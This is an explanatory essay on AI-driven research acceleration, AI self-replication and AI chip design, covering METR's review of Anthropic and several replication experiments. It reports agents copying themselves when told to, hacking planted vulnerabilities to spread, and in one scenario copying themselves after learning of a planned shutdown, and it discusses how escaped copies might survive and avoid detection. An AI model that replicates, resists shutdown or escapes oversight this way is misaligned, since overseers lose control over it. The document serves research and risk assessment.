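The index also covers a limited kind of work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani, cites METR's warning that the acceleration might apply only to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade, and not to "messy" ones. Training works best where a verifier is available, so one would expect models to improve on well-specified tasks first. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation. Models already solve most of the tasks, so the scores can no longer separate good models from better ones.

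METR may instead have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and growth in AECI has at times understated the growth in real-world effects. These possibilities are as hard to quantify as the reasons for a possible overestimate, which is a good reason to treat "about twice" as a rough estimate.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

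METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. Compute could still have kept doubling at the same intervals before and after October 2025, in which case it contributed to progress in both periods but can't explain why the second was faster.

The remaining possible causes of the acceleration include more staff, better methods and AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it as of October 2026, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

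If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is about 0.7. Without the added help from AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate, so that help makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the total acceleration is 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3.

All of these are far below the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported earlier in the year. The staff may have exaggerated, or may have been right about their own work but had to wait for chips to run their experiments. New ideas may also have become harder to find, which would hide part of the gain.

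METR's result does not show that the loop is self-sustaining either, because Anthropic was also adding chips and people.

METR "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" over the coming year in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments. It concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster progress. But it is not confident about the bottlenecks, because its view of them changed several times as it got more detailed information. Its assessment also covers only twelve months, while an intelligence explosion would require many doublings.

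### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions but could not reveal what had been removed.

A reader can therefore follow the argument from the index but cannot check the two conclusions that matter most for recursive self-improvement: that AI caused most of the acceleration and that no bottleneck is in sight. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful because, combined with figures for staff and chips, they might have let outsiders estimate the returns to research, r, at a leading AI company instead of inferring it from the history of computer chess or image recognition.

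Publishing everything would not have settled the matter, though. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. The concern about other companies is serious if fast progress is dangerous, but it would justify hiding almost any good evidence about recursive self-improvement, since such evidence usually shows what works.

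Both organisations had interests in the outcome. Anthropic was about to go public. METR noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

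### The August risk report

The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

In the public version of its risk report, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just under 2, with a comment that this was more likely too high than too low, but also an admission that the true figure might well exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

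Nobody can measure this quantity to two decimal places, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful in itself. The public wording was misleading because it sounded more certain than the private wording. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

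### The companies' own figures

AI companies publish many other figures about automation. Most of them count work done by or with AI, which is easier to count than progress:

| Figure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Code that the company accepted into its software | A routine line counts as much as a crucial one |
| Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | The same, per person | More code may not mean more research |
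| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Work that Claude leads under human supervision | Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings |
| Anthropic staff felt about 12 times as productive in October 2026 | Votes in informal polls | People are poor judges of what they would have done without AI |
| OpenAI reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September 2026 | Well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person several days | People direct the work and assess the results |
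| OpenAI's agents do 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour | The amount of agent activity | Agents can be busy without being useful |

**Merged code.** Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". But Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that it still implies a large gain. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Every economic model he tried then implies that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree.

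Suppose a researcher used to spend half of each day on code and half on everything else, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, she could at most double her projects and her useful code. If she writes eight times as much code, the proportions must have changed. She may be using code to replace other work, for example by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. That would fit Kwa's conclusion. Or much of the new code may be worth less than the old, in which case his assumption fails. A reader of Kwa's note gave the example of a team that can test more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before.

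**The share of research that Claude leads** is more relevant to the argument, because leading research involves more than writing code. That share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and some people have extrapolated from the rise. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and the company plausibly gets close to full automation by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work resembles the work Claude has already taken over. If Anthropic automated the easiest parts first, the last quarter of the work could take much longer to automate than the first.

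In the October polls, employees used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster they worked with the best internal model. The average estimate was about twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the votes as very weak evidence.

Even if people really were 12 times as fast, the company would speed up by less, because training runs would still take as long. Suppose a project needs four weeks of human work followed by four weeks of training runs. Making the human part 12 times as fast shortens the project from eight weeks to about four weeks and two days, so it finishes about 1.8 times as fast. The even split is only an illustration, but it shows how a twelvefold gain for individuals could make the company only about twice as fast.

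METR had reasons to distrust such answers before it visited Anthropic. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported that AI made them 3 times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. Even those answers may be too high. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and for counting one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

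Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's research intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people set the priorities and decide what to develop. More than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. Agents took part in more and more stages of research between January and August, but they rarely did high-level planning.

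OpenAI's other data mainly show how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August, the median researcher who worked with coding agents was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at customer prices. For the heaviest tenth of users, the figure was above $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company had more chips by then, so AI may explain only part of the increase.

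No outside organisation has published an estimate for OpenAI comparable to METR's for Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company, but they will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems rather than its rate of progress. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI's heavy use of agents has sped up its progress as much as Anthropic's appears to have done.

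### Faster researchers and unaided successors

Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" there. The assistance is still recursive if each model helps researchers build its successor faster.

This also helps reconcile METR's estimate with the experiment on unpublished conference papers that Salvaggio cites. In that experiment, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked the original researchers to judge the agents' work, and the researchers rejected it. An agent that can't tell a promising idea from a poor one can still double a laboratory's pace if people supply the ideas and the agent saves them two days of programming on each. The experiment counts against the view that the same agents could take over the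 laboratory, at least for open-ended research. But the study was small, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models.

AI now measurably helps companies build better AI, but no leading AI system has designed and trained a better successor without people. Whether anyone has observed recursive self-improvement depends on which of these the term means. Little more than a year ago, in late 2025, a writer could reasonably say that nobody had. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a survey from that August in which 132 Anthropic engineers said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their tasks, mainly the tedious ones.

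thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That could turn out to be right, but the data behind it mostly describe people who work faster with AI, and they leave open how well AI would do without those people. A company could test this by giving its agents a fixed supply of chips, keeping its staff out of the project, and comparing the resulting model with one that the staff had trained using the same resources. A-Evolve-Training came close to the first half of that test, but its agents handled only post-training and started from a baseline that people had prepared.

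## Self-replication in language models

Premise 3 holds that AI systems can copy themselves and keep the copies running. Any computer can duplicate a file, but a machine that has to build a copy of itself faces a logical problem. Recent experiments with language models use von Neumann's solution to this problem.

### A description used twice

A machine that builds a copy of itself needs a description of what to build. The copy needs one too, to reproduce in turn. If the description covers everything in the machine, it must include a description of itself, which must include another, and so on without end.

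Von Neumann avoided this by using one description twice. His machine has these parts:

- a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order
- a tape that describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not the tape

The constructor follows the tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the tape, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. This completes the offspring without the tape having to contain a description of itself.

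The same trick works in English. Anyone who obeys this instruction writes out the whole of it again:

> Write the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

The words in quotation marks serve as the tape. The writer uses them once to produce a new instruction and once to produce a new quotation. Living cells also use DNA in two ways, following it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

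In this scheme, offspring inherit changes to the tape. A dent in a machine's constructor isn't passed on, because the tape doesn't record it, but a mistake the copier makes on the tape is passed to later generations, provided that they can still reproduce.

### Copying, reproducing and evolving

A system reproduces only if its own activity makes the copy. A film that someone copies a million times has not reproduced, because people and computers did all the work. A population of reproducing systems evolves when its members differ, their offspring inherit the differences, and the differences affect how many offspring each member leaves.

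Selection can improve something that does not reproduce. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) gives the example of bus schedules, which planners often improve with programs that copy, alter and select them, although no schedule can copy itself. An agent that copies its own weight file does reproduce, but selection cannot improve it because the copies are identical.

A language model depends on computers, electricity and software that it did not make. Hintze argues that this doesn't rule out reproduction, because no known organism reproduces using only what it makes itself. Viruses use the machinery of the cells they infect, and people need mates and amino acids that their bodies can't produce. This is a good argument about how to define reproduction, but the dependence still affects whether the copies survive.

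### Breeding small language models

Hintze, who works on artificial life, wanted to know whether language models can meet a Darwinian definition of life. He compared five ways in which they might reproduce:

| Way of reproducing | What the child inherits | Where variation comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The exact weights | Nowhere | Works, but cannot evolve |
| Write a genome that trains each child | A program | Errors in writing it out | Very small models evolve |
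| Copy the weights and mutate them | Altered weights | Random changes | Populations die out, stop mutating or stall |
| Teach a child | The genome and some knowledge | Errors in writing and teaching | The genome passes on well, the knowledge poorly |
| Copy the weights and train the copy further | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | Not tested |

In the second row, the "genome" is the text of a computer program, and the cycle works like this:

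1. A fixed program called the box, which plays the part of the environment, runs the genome.
2. The genome sets up a small neural network and trains it on a single text, which is the genome itself.
3. The box prompts the trained network with "Let there be life!", and the network writes out the genome from memory.
4. The box runs the new text, and the cycle starts again.

The description has two uses, as in von Neumann's design. The box runs it, and the network learns to copy it. The box also prevents a child from copying its parent's weights, so the child can inherit only through the text.

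The first genome, the "minimal ancestor", is 1,791 bytes long, about a page of text. Its network has about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and had each model write 20 offspring. In the three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies. Every error in the others was fatal. One offspring, for example, saved its trained network as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the box could not find it.

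Of the 60 copies, 43 were perfect. If each byte has the same independent chance ε of being miscopied, then (1 − ε)^1791 = 43/60, so ε is about 1 in 5,400. At that error rate, only about 4% of the copies of a genome ten times as long would be perfect, so longer genomes need more accurate copying.

Every mutation to this ancestor was fatal, so none could be passed on. To show that offspring inherit mutations, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs a program. In one surviving offspring, "ever" had become "evs." in a comment. All 20 of its children had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

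Claude Opus 5.5 had written these genomes under Hintze's direction. To find out whether other models could write them too, he gave each a description of the box and up to five rounds of feedback. Five of nine leading models wrote a genome whose offspring also reproduced. So did two of seven open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with 14 to 32 billion parameters. He also ran eighteen models on local hardware, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and none succeeded. Many of the models were tested in only one conversation, so a failure is weak evidence that a model couldn't write such a genome. Opus 5.5 counts among the failures because its provider's content filter blocked the direct request.

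### What selection improved

To test selection, Hintze began with a deliberately bad replicator. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 lines, the "genes", that together set properties such as the network's width and how fast it learned. A mutation in one of these lines could make the replicator slightly better or worse instead of breaking it.

One hundred of these replicators competed in each generation, and each could use up to 40 trillion calculations. A replicator used C trillion to train its own network and one trillion to make each offspring, so it made 40 − C offspring, rounded down. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion for training, which left enough for 24 offspring. A replicator could therefore gain an advantage by using fewer calculations for training or by making more copies that worked.

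After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Hintze traced the improvement to two mutations, each of which deleted a line break and so disabled two genes. One made the network slightly wider, and the other made it learn faster.

An earlier run had selected parents only for speed. A mutant appeared that barely trained its network and so needed very little computation to reproduce. It accounted for 99 of the 100 parents chosen in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

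Hintze also followed single lineages for longer, each time continuing from the best of a few offspring. One lineage carried instructions for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. After 107 steps, which took 75 minutes on one graphics chip, it played perfectly. An ordinary search program with no language model improved about as fast, so the language model carried the solution but did not speed up the search.

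Hintze selected another lineage for copying itself accurately and with few resources, and the resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The lineage also lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, because a network can reproduce a fixed text without one. These changes made it better at replicating but worse as a language model. A third lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines containing these facts had mutated, and the model could answer 84 of the 100 questions about them.

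These results matter to the larger argument because people who expect a population of copies to become more intelligent often rely on evolution. In Hintze's experiments, evolution produced intelligent play only when he selected for it, and only in one small game.

### Weights as the genome

Retraining a large model for every child would take an enormous amount of compute. Copying the weights and changing a few would take far less. Hintze tried this with a network of 10,761 weights. The network output a program that copied the weights and mutated some at random, along with instructions for the block-catching game.

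Evolving the network through random changes to its weights worked badly. The ancestor handled 50% of the game's trials correctly, and after up to 5,000 generations, its surviving descendants averaged 57 to 60%. Most of the text the network wrote was the copying program, so a random change was more likely to damage that program than to improve the game instructions. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out.

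Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In nearly all of their members, the line of code that mutates the weights had become a comment, which the computer skips. A replicator with this change loses no offspring to bad mutations, so its descendants take over. Because those descendants are exact copies, evolution stops. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 of the new populations died out.

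He concludes that a lineage of models that copy their own weights is unlikely to evolve in this way. That seems right for blind changes to weights, though he tested only tiny networks and a few designs. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improved by editing their code, although an outside program ran the selection. An agent that copied its weights exactly could still pass on such edits, so exact copying does not rule out evolution of the whole system.

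### The cost of teaching a child

The tiny models store almost nothing except their genome. To test whether a real model could pass on its knowledge, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model already trained on about 36 trillion tokens. It was too small to write a genome, so he trained it to reproduce one from memory.

When the genome runs, the parent first generates a large amount of text. The program then trains a blank network, the child, to match the probabilities that the parent assigns to every possible next token. The child learns more from these probabilities than from the text alone, because they also show how likely the parent was to generate each alternative token.

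Training a child model on two billion tokens of lessons took about two days on a rented NVIDIA H200 chip and cost $100 to $200. The child copied the genome well enough that most of its offspring worked, but on seven benchmarks its advantage over guessing was only about a third of its parent's. It retained more of the facts in which the parent had the highest confidence and did worst on text unlike the parent's writing, a loss related to model collapse. Hintze could not tell whether longer training would close the gap.

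Training a population of 100 children on ten billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on a single high-end consumer graphics card. The smallest model that managed to write a genome has 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as this one. Large companies have enough chips for this kind of training and already train small models on the output of larger ones. Getting enough computing power is much harder for an amateur or for a model that has escaped its developers' control.

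### Agents that copied themselves when told to

Most work on self-replicating AI has studied models copying their weights directly, which avoids the cost of training. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested agents built on two open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters each, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate working copy that did not depend on the original.

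The agent with Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and the one with Alibaba's in nine. One failed trial ended when the agent shut down its own model server, which it had flagged as possibly blocking the copy's. In another, the agent started a dummy server in place of the copy's language model. In a separate demonstration, the researchers told an agent to replicate and to pass the same instruction on to its copy, and the copy also replicated.

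The team's larger follow-up in March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested whether 32 systems could copy themselves, this time to a separate virtual machine. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two each succeeded seven times, and even a system using a model with 14 billion parameters succeeded three times. Systems whose models scored higher on a general benchmark tended to replicate more often.

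OpenAI and Google had reported that their leading models could complete only a few of the tasks involved in replication. Pan's team thinks the companies' tests failed to bring out the models' full abilities, and its own control program prompted the models to plan in more detail. The tasks also differed. Pan's agents found nearly everything they needed in one folder, including their weights and a script for starting the model. The instruction specified where to request the second machine and included the login details. The researchers count this step as "resource acquisition", but the agents did not have to spend money or break into a system.

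The agents still had to work out the order of the steps, install software the researchers had deliberately left out, and recover from errors, sometimes over more than 30 rounds. The trials are therefore good evidence that models from 2024 could deploy a copy of themselves on a machine someone had given them, but they provide little evidence about whether those agents could have obtained one on their own.

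### Component tasks

RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) covers more of the process by splitting it into 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, running a copy on new computers, and keeping it running for a long time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, did well on many of the tasks, but models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. The institute later reported that success rates on component tasks like these had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

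An agent can do well on the individual steps of replication but rarely complete the whole process. Suppose replication takes eight steps and an agent has an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each. It will complete all eight in 0.6^8, or less than 2%, of its attempts. If its chance at each step rises to 95%, it will complete all eight in 66% of attempts. A moderate further improvement on individual steps could therefore produce a sudden improvement in full replication. An agent can retry some steps, but others, such as getting past a security alarm, may allow only one attempt.

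*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it considered point in opposite directions. The rating covers systems up to mid-2025 and describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. The paper also points out that fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, a researcher can't responsibly release a self-replicating agent on the internet to find out how far it spreads.

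### Break-ins and TV boxes

Tests in 2026 removed one of the main simplifications in Pan's work. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), agents had to break into another computer before they could install a copy there. The tests came from Palisade Research, an AI safety group, and Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* gives these success rates:

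| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% |

In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. The researchers then stopped the run while the last copy was still working.

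Only the first two rows describe self-replication. GPT-5.4 and Claude could not install copies of themselves because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' weights private. Their scores show that they could carry out most of the steps of replication if they had their own weights, but stealing those weights from a well-guarded company would be a separate and probably much harder task.

The researchers had also planted the security weaknesses. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared the test computers to "soft jelly". He thought the result would look much less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He agreed that this was probably the first time an AI model had exploited weaknesses to copy itself onto a new server.

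In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether a model could spread across cheap household devices instead of datacenters. Such devices usually have poor security, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with nine billion parameters could get itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

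*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, could complete the whole sequence in a simplified test, reaching all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. The researchers treat this result as an upper bound because the devices required no authentication at the point of entry.

They project that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, but this comparison is based on a simplified test. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports Anthropic's caveat that nobody has demonstrated a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

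### Whether agents would try

In nearly all of these tests, people told the agents to replicate, so the tests mostly measured whether agents could do it rather than whether they would try to on their own. In one scenario from the March 2025 tests, an agent working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down. In some runs it copied itself elsewhere without being explicitly told to.

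*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an agent that must keep an online service responsive while an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of it to free up computers. Starting more copies is a sensible way to do this, so an agent might ignore a limit on copies without any wish to survive. This may be a more realistic route to unwanted replication than a dramatic escape, though it would begin on computers that the owner controls and could switch off.

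A person could also start self-replication deliberately. The agent's own tendency to replicate would then matter little, and the practical limit would be whether the copies could keep running.

### Why copying is not surviving

A copy of a model needs chips and electricity for as long as it runs. A replicating agent can pay for these, steal them or find someone willing to provide them.

On Hintze's figures, renting an H200 costs about $50 to $100 a day. A model the size of Qwen3.6-27B needs roughly one high-end chip, so each copy would have to earn about that much to keep running, and more to fund another copy. A copy could sell honest work, but anyone can run the same open-weight model at the same cost, so competition would push the price of that work down towards the cost of the chips and leave little money for more copies. To earn more, it would need something that ordinary copies lack,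 such as unusual skill, loyal customers or the proceeds of fraud. It would also need a way to receive and spend money, which often involves the kind of identity checks that models struggled with in RepliBench.

An agent pays nothing for stolen computers, but the cheapest ones are very weak. Zhou and Freeman's team ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, a 32-step job using 500 tokens per step would take more than eleven hours. In a full day, the boxes would produce about 34,000 tokens, worth about three cents at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

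A smaller model runs faster but makes more mistakes. Saxton gave a model with one billion parameters control of three devices in his home, and it reported switching on a garage light that does not exist.

Larger models are more capable, but they are also easier to notice when they copy themselves. O'Reilly points out that an intruder who sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new computer would be conspicuous. Hintze also thinks a large current model would be easy to detect if it tried to spread covertly, though better hardware and algorithms could change this.

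To keep going, a population must replace copies at least as fast as it loses them. Let each copy make b new copies a day, and let a fraction d of the copies disappear each day because owners find them, repair the security weakness or unplug the device. The population N then changes at the rate

dN/dt = (b − d) · N.

Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. If the population would double every three days with no losses, the copying rate b is about 0.23 per day, and the population will shrink if the average copy lasts less than about 4.3 days. It will also run out of vulnerable devices eventually, even if nobody tries to stop it. But a population spread over many households can't be shut down from one place, and removing most of the copies might not end it, because the rest could multiply again if they could still find vulnerable devices.

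*Personality self replicators* describes an easier way for AI agents to replicate, which doesn't require moving model weights. An agent of the OpenClaw type consists of a few text files that set its character, goals and memory, plus open-source software that sends requests to a language model elsewhere. It only has to copy the text files to replicate. Heritable variation is also easy, because an agent can edit its files before copying them. But each copy still needs access to a model, and a company that provides the model can cut off the account.

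So far, model weights have spread most successfully when people wanted them. Developers around the world download open-weight models and pay for the computers that run them. A society of AI systems could grow large this way without any model escaping or being stolen, but it would last only while people found it useful, unless other systems took over supporting it.

### What replication adds to self-improvement

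Copying a model can quickly add workers to a research project, because every copy has the skills that the original learned in training, whereas each new human researcher needs years of education. A company can start copies of its own model, so the hundreds of thousands of copies in Forethought's scenario would not need to replicate themselves. Self-replication adds workers only if the new copies run on computers that the company would not have provided.

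Running more copies of a model on the same chips does not necessarily get more work done. If one copy already uses the chips fully, a second has to share them. Identical copies also have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may all overlook the approach that works.

Replication can also supply variants for selection. Animal breeders use a simple formula for how much this helps:

R = h² · S.

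S is how far the selected parents exceed the population average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the share of the differences between parents that offspring inherit. If 100 agents vary in ability with a standard deviation of one point and someone keeps only the best, S is about 2.5 points. The offspring will then be about 2.5 points better on average than the original population if they inherit all of the difference, and about 1.25 points better if they inherit half. If the agents were exact copies and the best one was just lucky, h² is zero and the next generation will be no better.

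The formula assumes that someone can tell which agents are better, so replication does not remove the need for a verifier. Without an outside test, selection favours the traits that leave the most surviving copies. Those traits may have nothing to do with intelligence, and some could harm people. Selection also needs variation. If every agent descends from one model and they all edit their code in similar ways, selection will soon use up the useful differences.

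Replicating software can take over a larger share of the world's existing chips, but once those run out, a growing population of AI systems needs someone or something to make more hardware.

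## Redesigning and building their own hardware

Premise 4 holds that AI systems can redesign and build their own hardware, or, in more ambitious versions, transform the very materials they consist of. It covers several claims, which get stronger down this list:

- AI systems design better chips, and people manufacture them.
- Robots under AI control run the chip plants and power stations.
- Machinery makes complete copies of itself from soil and sunlight.
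- Machines rearrange matter molecule by molecule into whatever they need.

Max Tegmark uses the name "Life 3.0" for life that would design its own hardware as well as its software. *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, a Scientific American excerpt from his 2017 book, defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. Bacteria are Life 1.0, because both their bodies and their behaviour come from evolution. People are Life 2.0, because their bodies also come from evolution but they design much of their own software by learning languages and skills. Tegmark says the boundaries are fuzzy, and suggests that people with artificial knees and pacemakers might count as Life 2.1.

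This definition covers design but not manufacture. The economist Robin Hanson complains in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, published on Overcoming Bias, that Tegmark's book contains little about redesigning hardware and is mostly about a future singularity.

### AI in chip design

Google researchers introduced AlphaChip in 2020. It handles floorplanning, the step of chip design in which engineers decide where to put large blocks of circuitry. A good layout keeps the wires short and leaves room for them. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time and learns from the score it receives for each finished layout. According to Data Center Dynamics, a 2021 paper in Nature claimed that the method saved thousands of hours of human work on each new generation of Google's AI chips.

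Other specialists could not confirm that AlphaChip was better than existing methods. A group led by Andrew Kahng compared it with human experts and with simulated annealing, an old technique that makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting the ones that make it worse. Communications of the ACM reports that the experts and simulated annealing did better in most of the cases the group tested. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not run the method as published, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, used it in its chips. Chip-design experts told Communications of the ACM that this still did not prove AlphaChip equal to commercial tools.

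*Nature* investigated and later published an addendum. The encyclopedia article *AlphaChip (controversy)* explains that the study used coordinate data from commercial design software without disclosing it. If AlphaChip started from positions that another program had computed, its results may be partly due to that program.

People on both sides of the dispute over AlphaChip had commercial interests. Igor Markov, a prominent critic, worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who created AlphaChip, now run Ricursive Intelligence, a chip-design company. In *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, credits AlphaChip with work on four generations of Google's chips. Repeated use suggests that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't show that they were better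 than the alternatives.

Language models have since begun to help design chips as well. In June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. OpenAI says that its own models sped up parts of the design work, and that the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), whom OpenAI invited to benchmark the chip, count from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, and get about 16 months. According to Tom's Hardware, it is unclear how extensively the companies used AI. Without a similar project that did not use AI, there is no good way to tell how much time the models saved.

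Jalapeño does create a loop, because models help design a chip that will run later models. But TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chip and Celestica, a Canadian company, builds the servers, as Fortune (2026) reports. The companies planned to deploy the chip by the end of 2026, about 30 months after hiring began. Even if the first 16 months had taken no time, the other 14 would have remained, so the project would have finished only about twice as fast.

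### How much of itself a factory can make

To do without TSMC and Celestica, AI systems would need machinery that can make more machinery. Engineers use the word "closure" for the share of its own parts, materials and energy that such a system can supply. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, divide the requirements into three:

- **Matter:** the system can obtain the materials and make and assemble every part.
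- **Energy:** it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do so.
- **Information:** it can control the whole process.

They find no fundamental obstacle to complete closure. Together, the factories in the United States can produce more factories, since they produced the existing ones. On a smaller scale, Henry Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit turned ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations into finished cars, though it did not produce copies of itself. Computer viruses already have information closure, because they copy themselves without human direction.

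Freitas and Merkle also call an economy self-replicating even if people control it, as long as it produces all of its own structure. That is reasonable as a definition, but to outlast human support, a machine society would also need information closure.

Partial closure is much easier, and a simple calculation shows what it leaves undone. Suppose a 1,000-tonne plant can make 90% of its own parts by mass. After ten doublings it has grown to 1,000 × 2^10 = 1,024,000 tonnes. It has added 1,023,000 tonnes, and a tenth of that, or 102,300 tonnes, had to come from somewhere else. Higher closure reduces the imports but does not stop them from doubling each time the plant does:

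| Share of its mass the plant can make | Imports over ten doublings | Imports for the tenth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 102,300 tonnes | 51,200 tonnes |
| 96% | 40,920 tonnes | 20,480 tonnes |
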